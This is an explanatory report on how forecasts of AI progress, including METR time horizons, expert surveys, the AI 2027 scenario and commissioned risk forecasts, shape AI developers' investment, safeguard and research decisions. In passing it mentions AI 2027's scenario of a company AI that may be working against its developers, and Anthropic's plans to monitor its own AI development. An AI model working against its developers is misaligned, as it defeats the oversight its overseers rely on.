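# How forecasts about advanced AI inform the strategy and decisions of AI developers

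## Which forecasts matter to an AI developer, and which decisions could they change?

An AI developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. These companies commit money and staff years before they know how capable their systems will be. They order chips and electricity for models that nobody has designed yet, and they prepare safeguards against abilities those models may not have. So their leaders always act on some view of the future, even if nobody has written it down.

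A forecast is a view written down with a date, a quantity or a probability, so that others can check it later. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as humans do. Timelines get most of the public attention, but a developer also needs to forecast what compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) will cost, how many customers will pay, and when a model will be good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards.

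### The kinds of forecast

The simplest forecasting method is to plot past measurements and extend the trend. This is convenient because it requires no theory of why the measurements rise, but the forecast will be wrong if the trend changes.

Another method is to ask experts. The largest such survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, which is nearly the same question, the date moved to 2116. Researchers who were asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.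 A single date from a survey like this therefore depends heavily on how the question was asked.

Forecasting panels survey the same people repeatedly to build a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a panel of over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Metaculus, a public website, pools predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Prediction markets also pool predictions, but participants bet money on them.

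Compute-based models estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress a given ability requires, then project when developers will have that much. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, maintains one of the best known. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes one possible future in detail. Such a scenario is useful for testing plans even if nobody thinks it the most likely one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, reviews all these methods. It recommends treating timelines in general the way defence planners treat contingencies such as war, working out a response without first agreeing on how likely the event is.

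Finally, a developer has its own measurements, which give it more information than any outsider has. OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish research tasks its staff give them. Anthropic scores every model it trains, including those it never releases. Sarma and colleagues think the leading indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that developers are best placed to track it.

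### METR's time horizon

The measurement that people extrapolate most often comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR has people do a large set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can take this form:

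P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, if the task is of the type METR uses. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 12 hours, or that it can be trusted with anything a person does in a day and a half of work.

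Task-completion time horizons have risen very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR added the last model to its chart using that set of tasks in May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

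Measuring a model's limit requires tasks it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left to show where its ability ran out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the model's 50% horizon. It puts the 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons together determine the curve above (β is about 0.6), which implies that the model has about a one-in-three chance of completing a task that takes a person a 40-hour week.

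GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. Opus 4.6 doubled the 50% horizon but barely changed the 80% horizon. A manager deciding how much work to leave unchecked should probably look at the change in the 80% horizon.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for old models went down and those for recent ones went up. A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30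 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To see what this does to a forecast, take the arithmetic of a steady trend:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

In April the AI Futures Project was forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings, which would last until autumn 2029 at his new estimate of 4 months per doubling, or until early 2031 at his old estimate of 5.5 months. His actual median was earlier, in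 mid-2028, because the group's model also lets progress accelerate. By August the group had lost some confidence in this approach, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

METR's tasks may also not resemble real work, since they are scored automatically and few involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. Witkin concludes from this in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, given how consistently successive models have improved on it, but there is a gap between the benchmark and real work, and developers' own data now give some idea of its size. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI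 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates suggest a 50% time horizon of around two to four hours, or lower, for models newer than Opus 4.6.

Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in practice. He seems right about what AI does now, but it's less clear whether he is right about how fast it is improving. He finds slow growth at 80% success between June and October, yet the two OpenAI success rates were 23% and 13% as recently as March. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over to AI.

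METR has since tried to repair the measure by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the main result is that models keep improving on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but lag on tasks that someone has to judge. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a similar result when it tried six models on its own office work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

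### How far apart the timelines are

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward again, and it now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The table compares this with other well-known forecasts. Each date is the point by which the forecasters see a 50% chance of arrival, except in the first row, where they say only that arrival in that year is likely.

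| Who, and when | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A developer would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests in conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | None | August 2028 |
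| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |

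Some of these people are forecasting different things. An AI that does AI research could exist well before one that outperforms nearly every lawyer and accountant. The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that its median expert gives that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so without the assumption the chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

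Some of the gap arises because the panel and Metaculus figures predate the METR study of 5 November that changed the AI Futures Project's view. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's interpretation that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, under even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4%.

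Outsiders have good reason not to change their views much because of one study. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing, and the AI Futures Project admits that it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. Its various methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (in *Quickly, There's No Time*) thinks the update is in the right direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Anthropic's executives have less reason than outsiders to hold back, because they can read the redacted evidence.

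### The decisions, and who makes them

Whether a forecast is useful to a developer depends on how long the decision it informs takes to carry out. Developers rarely publish these lead times, so the ones given here are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Decision | Rough lead time | What it needs a forecast of |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, power and chips | One to several years | Customer demand, compute needed for future models |
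| Research direction | Months to two years | Which methods will keep paying off |
| Safeguards | Months to years | When a dangerous ability will appear |
| Release of a model | Weeks to months | Misuse, rivals' releases |
| Hiring | Months | How much work AI will take over |
| Corporate structure | A year or more | Capital needs, who should hold control |

The data centre decisions in the top row are hard to base on forecasts. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast substantially between August and November, and a company can't redesign a half-built data centre every three months. A release decision can wait for new test results, so it depends much less on a long-range forecast.

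A late forecast does the most damage when a developer needs it to prepare safeguards. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached the threshold. METR's best estimate for October was that the pace of progress had about doubled, though only part of the increase was due to AI. If the security work takes a year, someone needed to forecast this acceleration in autumn 2025.

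Forecasts of what coding agents can do could also change how many people a developer hires. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and iXBT reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute.

Few people make these decisions. At OpenAI, Sam Altman and his executives run the company under a board that a nonprofit foundation appoints, and a safety committee can hold back a release. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders have the most say, and a trust whose members own no stake in the company elects part of the board. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, but its parent company Alphabet controls the capital budget. A forecast about data centres might therefore convince everyone at Google DeepMind but change no decisions if Alphabet's finance executives never see it.

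### What counts as influence

The American sociologist Carol Weiss spent much of her career studying how decision-makers use research. Her article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguished seven kinds of use, which later writers usually group into three.

Instrumental use means using a finding to help choose an action. An example would be Anthropic's executives bringing the security work forward because staff projected that the company would cross its line next summer.

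A forecast is used conceptually when it changes how someone thinks without settling any particular choice. For example, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, revised his predictions after the METR study and said, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance of catastrophe within six months. His revision alone doesn't show whether OpenAI did anything differently.

Symbolic use of a forecast means using it to justify a decision already made. A company does this if it orders a data centre and then shows investors METR's rising curve.

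A forecast that changed a company's decision can look the same from outside as one that was only cited to support it. In both cases, an executive cites a forecast and the company does something that fits it. The forecast changed the decision only if it arrived beforehand, the person who decided knew of it, and the choice would otherwise have been different. The last condition is by far the hardest to establish. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because they want different things or face different constraints, so an executive's belief in a forecast doesn't show that it changed the decision. Better evidence would be a memo that records what the company planned before the forecast came in, or a rule, set in advance, that ties an action to a specific forecast value. An executive's later recollection is weaker evidence, particularly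 when it flatters the company.

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their $500 billion data-centre plan, in January 2025, and METR published its first time horizons that March. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reporter who visited METR writes that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into data centres and chips in hopes of keeping the time-horizon curve rising. That may be true of some of the spending, but the published curve can't have prompted the Stargate announcement.

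## Do outside forecasts reach the people who run AI developers?

Outside forecasts reach staff at AI developers and, in a few cases, the people in charge. But there is very little public evidence that any of them changed what a developer did. Several forecasters say that their work informed companies' decisions but that the details are confidential.

A forecast can reach a developer in several ways. The company can commission it, or its staff can read a published scenario. Outside researchers can measure the company's models and report what they find. The company can also hire forecasters or set up its own forecasting team. The table shows how strong the public evidence is for each route. Here, "senior decision-makers" means founders, chief executives, board members, trustees, and the executives who control budgets, training runs and releases.

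| Route | Reached someone at a developer | Reached senior decision-makers | Changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned forecasts | Yes, according to the forecasters | Implied, without names | Forecasters say they informed decisions, without details |
| Published scenarios (*AI 2027*) | Yes, some reviewers and exercise participants | A former OpenAI board member reviewed it | The authors name no case |
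| Outside measurement | Yes, METR worked inside Anthropic | Yes, an OpenAI board member revised his predictions | No decision identified |
| Staff who move | Yes | Unclear | No decision identified |
| In-house teams | Yes | Yes, a co-founder leads Anthropic's | Anthropic gives two examples, neither of them a forecast |

### The dispute over commissioned forecasts

For about a year, Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026), he argued that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to give, had spent close to $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. He could point to results from other causes the movement funds, such as about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity and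 hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, but to nothing comparable for forecasting.

His explanation was that forecasters start with a tool and then look for problems it might solve, much as blockchain enthusiasts do. He argued that if forecasts on important questions were valuable, donors would mostly pay teams to answer those questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and software. He suspected the funding continues because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

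The $100 million is a rough figure. Abramovitch added up totals from a funder's grant spreadsheets, and he wrongly listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, as having received millions. Its representative replied that most of its income comes from client projects. The total also includes a lot of work that wasn't aimed at AI developers. For example, when Abramovitch posted *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the forum LessWrong, the organiser of a yearly survey of AI predictions commented that the survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and who predicts it best, rather than to produce forecasts directly useful for important decisions. So Abramovitch could be right about most of the money and still be wrong about the small part that paid for work with AI companies.

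Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), made roughly that case in a reply under Abramovitch's post. He wrote that FRI had informed decisions on frontier companies' "capability scaling policies", the published safety frameworks in which a developer states which capabilities require which safeguards. He said he couldn't share many of the details, but added in a later comment that this work had mostly assessed the risk of AI helping with biological or cyber attacks, and how well safeguards would reduce it.

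The best-documented case in his reply concerns a funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Participants in an FRI forecasting tournament predicted that AI models would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. FRI also found that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy later asked researchers to propose better benchmarks. It cited the tournament in its public write-up and told FRI that the tournament had played a role. This is decent evidence of influence, because the forecast came before the decision and the funder acknowledged its role. A similar statement from an AI developer would settle much of the dispute.

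### What a developer could get from a commissioned forecast

Rosenberg thinks conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some event occurs or someone takes an action, are often the most helpful to decision-makers. One reason, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that executives who hear only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether their actions would change that chance.

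For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that risk would change if language models reached certain abilities and if various safeguards were in place. A developer could use the answers to decide which test result should prompt which safeguard.

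A later commission was fully public. In August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, told FRI that it was running a trial and wanted forecasts of the results. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models to complete all three core tasks. Only 5% did, a slightly smaller share than in the group without them.

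The forecasters also said in advance that their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. The client, dates, questions and outcome are public for this forecast, but none of these is public for FRI's work with developers.

### The rejoinders

Abramovitch replied that people who work in forecasting should assume they overrate it, and he offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the private evidence. He also asked FRI to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it. His proposal amounts to this:

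value of a forecast = value of the better decision × increase in the chance of making it

Suppose a safeguard would prevent $200 million of expected harm and a developer was already 85% likely to adopt it. A forecast that made adoption certain would be worth 15% of $200 million, or $30 million. If the developer was already certain to adopt the safeguard, the forecast would be worth nothing, even if every executive read it and the company cited it in its safety framework.

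Another critic wrote that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without FRI. He also worried that FRI might have made their policies worse, since the superforecasters in its tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists roughly agree on biological and cyber risks, which are the subject of most of FRI's work with companies. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about worse policies, but it doesn't address whether the companies would have behaved the same way without FRI.

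An inaccurate forecast can make a developer's policy worse. Rosenberg said he was underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress, because they often underestimate it. A company that relied on such a forecast would have its safeguards ready too late. The Active Site forecasters expected too much of the models, which could lead a company to restrict a useful product unnecessarily.

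The Swift Centre's representative, in a claim much like FRI's, wrote that the centre had worked with frontier AI labs to inform their decisions. He wouldn't give specifics, but hinted that the work resembled testing models for dangerous behaviour. He thought the funding had gone to platforms and research when it should have gone to helping decision-makers directly. One reader objected that helping the labs make decisions was probably harmful because it might speed them up.

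A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, speaking for himself, agreed that people were more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but thought it was too early to expect proof. He knew of no important institution that could act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. When he investigated a grant to a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed treated accurate forecasts as a by-product. They valued forecasting because it made them ask useful questions and find out exactly where they disagreed. If forecasting helps through these discussions, outsiders will rarely be able to trace a decision back to a particular number.

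Nobody in the dispute had experimental evidence. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for predicting research results, said she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. She defended forecasting against Abramovitch, but thought the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them.

### What an outsider can conclude

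We can be fairly confident that developers ask outsiders for help with their safety policies. FRI and the Swift Centre say so, as does GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes a growing number of requests for expert input, including from AI companies writing their safety and security policies. All three organisations benefit from saying this, but a false claim would be risky because the companies could deny it. One commenter also had the impression that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning.

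Even if a company pays for a forecast, the forecast may not change anything, since the company might have commissioned it to defend a safeguard it had already chosen. Rosenberg agreed with another commenter that stating that forecasting informed a policy isn't enough.

An outsider can't conclude that Abramovitch is right either. If the successes are confidential, the public record would look much the same whether FRI had changed ten policies or none. His argument still has some force, because a company could confirm that a forecast had mattered without revealing much, for example in one sentence naming the safeguard and the date.

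FRI says it shows its confidential case studies to its funders, so the funders' behaviour might indicate how convincing the studies are, but this evidence is mixed. Coefficient Giving, which has been a major funder of forecasting, announced in a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

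### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was the first major release of the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote much of it to make it more readable. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI gradually takes over its research. By April 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy. The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain's leaders must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them. Senior decision-makers at real AI developers face that kind of decision, so it would be useful to know whether they read *AI 2027*.

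Some people close to those who run AI developers commented on drafts of the scenario. The AI Futures Project says in *About Us* that hundreds of people reviewed the text, and it thanks many of them by name, including Holden Karnofsky, who had recently joined Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. This shows that people from developers may have influenced the scenario, but not that the scenario influenced developers.

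Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also taken part in the group's tabletop exercise, in which players act out the scenario from April 2027 onwards. The group had run it more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people each time, including congressional staff, journalists and others from outside the developers. The group reports that many participants found the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might go. This is conceptual use by researchers, who don't usually decide what a company builds or releases.

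The 2026 dispute was partly about whether *AI 2027* counts as a success for forecasting. A forecaster at the Swift Centre asked Abramovitch why it didn't count, since it had clearly moved public debate and, he thought, the US vice-president had read it. Lifland, commenting on LessWrong, distinguished it from the kind of forecasting associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which many people each spend a little time putting a number on a well-defined question. He agreed that this kind doesn't have a great track record so far. He was more excited about work like *AI 2027*, which he values mainly for the new ways of thinking it introduces.

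Abramovitch answered that he was mostly, but not only, criticising Tetlock's kind of forecasting. He expected *AI 2027*'s more aggressive predictions to fail and to make people who worry about AI safety look like the boy who cried wolf. The accuracy of those predictions is discussed later. Lifland's answer makes the scenario's influence hard to detect, because executives who read it and started to worry about theft of their models might spend more on security without ever mentioning it. A chief executive's public comment on *AI 2027*, friendly or hostile, would show that the executive had noticed it, but not what the company did next.

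### Measurements and outside reviews

The best public evidence that outside work reaches senior people is that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI director, said he revised his predictions because of METR's study of Anthropic. There is no evidence this specific for any of the commissioned forecasts. However, the evidence about Christiano doesn't show that his revised predictions changed a decision by OpenAI's board.

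METR has also criticised a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, which covered, among other things, the danger from AI that automates research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's main objections was that a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

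METR told Anthropic that the evidence for a conclusion it had reached was too weak, which is the kind of message an outside forecaster would need to be able to deliver. The case for influence would be stronger if Anthropic had said which plans it changed in response. METR later measured the speed of Anthropic's research from inside the company, but it isn't clear that the criticism played any part in that.

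### People who move between forecasting and developers

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of AI progress from 2022 to 2026 that the AI Futures Project says has held up well. He later joined OpenAI as a governance researcher and worked on scenario planning. While he was there several years ago, OpenAI's leaders could have consulted an experienced scenario writer on their own staff.

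What OpenAI did with Kokotajlo's work is much less clear. The AI Futures Project mentions his job there but no decision that resulted from it. When he left, he called for more transparency from the top AI companies, which suggests that he hadn't persuaded OpenAI on that point while he worked there. His call doesn't show whether his scenarios affected other plans, such as hiring or security.

Outside researchers also join AI developers. The economist Anton Korinek reviewed *AI 2027* before publication and has since joined Anthropic, on leave from the University of Virginia, to lead work on how very powerful AI could reshape the economy. Anthropic has also hired Zoë Hitzig, who previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economic research to the training and development of its models. Her job is more relevant here because working with the people who train models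 gives her a route into decisions that someone who only publishes reports doesn't have.

A developer that hires a forecaster probably wants their expertise, but the hire is weak evidence that it acts on their forecasts. Hiring also makes forecasts harder to interpret, because a company's agreement with an outside forecast counts for less if many of the same people shaped both views. For example, people at developers reviewed *AI 2027*, which the Swift Centre's forecasters worked on, and one of its reviewers now works at Anthropic.

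### The Anthropic Institute

In early 2026, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an organisation within the company that studies how its AI is affecting the world, under co-founder Jack Clark. The Institute combines three existing teams, which test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use them, and track their effect on jobs and the economy. Anthropic said at the launch that the Institute was also working to forecast AI progress, and that what it learned would inform how the whole company acts.

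Anthropic (2026) was more definite in the research agenda it published in May, which said that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes." For example, the agenda said, Anthropic might share data that it would otherwise have kept private, as it does in its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work. It might also release technology differently, as when its analyses of cyber threats feed into initiatives like Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme.

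These examples are more specific than anything FRI or the Swift Centre has made public, and the first includes what Anthropic would otherwise have done. However, both are based on research into how people use AI now or what threats it poses, rather than on forecasts. This isn't surprising, because the forecasting effort was still new at the launch.

The team may also struggle to change minds. In its launch statement, Anthropic already predicted far more dramatic progress within two years and called the acceleration of AI one of its core convictions. Rosenberg thinks that chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 informs a lot of the company's work. Anthropic can easily accept a forecast that confirms this view, so its acceptance would reveal little about the team's influence. It would be more informative if the team forecast that progress was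 about to slow and Anthropic then ordered fewer chips.

Anthropic expects the Institute's work to become an important input for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects part of its board, and it drew up the research agenda with the Trust. This gives the Institute's work a direct route to senior decision-makers. The trustees don't order chips or release models, but a forecast that worried them could affect whom they put on the board. The agenda also includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions if AI suddenly began improving itself very fast. As of May, the drill was a research question, not an established practice.

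The drawback is that the trustees would be judging Anthropic partly on information from a team that one of its founders leads. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But outsiders can't see most of the data that the Institute can. A sensible compromise would be for the trustees to also hear from outsiders with inside access, such as METR, which has already found weaknesses in one of Anthropic's risk analyses.

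The clearest public evidence from the other developers is different. OpenAI's executives can use the company's measurements of its own agents to make their own forecasts. Google and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that works on AI safety and security. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, and that it did its work in anticipation of the capabilities AI would develop. If so, developers paid for safety research because of the capabilities they expected AI to have. Attributing that funding to an outside forecast would require knowing whose expectation it was and which grant it led to.

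## How have forecasts shaped what developers choose to research?

Forecasts have most clearly affected AI research when a developer's own researchers made them. In 2017, OpenAI's founders estimated that AGI would take far more compute than a charity could pay for. By 2020, their colleagues could predict how much a language model would improve if they trained it with more compute. Both forecasts were reasons to research ever larger models. The forecasts behind safety research have mostly been vaguer, and it's harder to show that they changed what anyone worked on.

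### What OpenAI thought AGI would cost

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) recounts that co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, and co-founder Elon Musk urged them to announce $1 billion. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

In February 2016, during OpenAI's first months, its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, told Elon Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters of chips "play a less important role". By June 2017, he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Experience seems to have changed his mind, as his colleagues were training an AI to play the video game Dota 2 and it needed far more compute than they had expected. OpenAI (2024)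 published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

In a July 2017 email, Sutskever argued that AI breakthroughs had usually come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and make models bigger if they train faster. Hardware speed therefore limits what researchers can discover. He expected hardware to get ten times faster every year for four or five years, and he thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He recommended that OpenAI expand from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus running costs, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020.

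The next day, Brockman met Musk and told him that all three men now doubted a nonprofit was the right structure. Nine days after Sutskever's email, Brockman proposed a for-profit that would combine AI research and hardware starting in 2018. The negotiations failed that September because Musk wanted control, and he left in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn and remained under the nonprofit.

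This case does well on the test for influence because the estimate came before the decision and the same people made both. Sutskever's 2016 email also shows what he believed beforehand. OpenAI was a nonprofit that had raised about $135 million and couldn't have spent billions a year, so it's hard to see how it could have acted on the estimate without changing its structure or finding a very rich owner.

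The estimate didn't need to be accurate to have this effect, because the founders would have faced the same choice if it had been $2 billion or $500 billion. The $10 billion figure looks far too low now that OpenAI and its partners have announced a data-centre plan costing 50 times as much. In the same email, Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which didn't happen.

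Musk, Sutskever and Brockman also had other motives. Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, before anyone had calculated how much compute AGI would need. In 2017 he also worried about competition from China. That September, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to him that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their decisions in the negotiations.

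OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from the nonprofit. Both sides have reason to be selective, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of cherry-picking court filings. But the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, and the September admission also appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection by Internal Tech Emails drawn from court records. The compute estimate probably explains why OpenAI needed so much capital, but it is less clear how far it explains the terms the founders wanted.

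### "AI and compute"

OpenAI made its view of compute public in May 2018. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much compute had gone into well-known AI systems since 2012 and found that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. The yearly growth follows from the doubling time:

growth in a year = 2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5

OpenAI rounded this to a factor of ten. It thought the trend could last several more years, because the largest training runs used only a few million dollars' worth of chips, companies could afford far more, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, but said that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing safety and misuse.

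If a run needs $5 million of chips and its cost grows tenfold every year, the cost will reach $1 trillion in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would delay this only briefly. Within two months, Carey (2018) objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. He was right that the pace couldn't last. Over the decade to 2022, compute doubled about every six months, or grew roughly fourfold a year.

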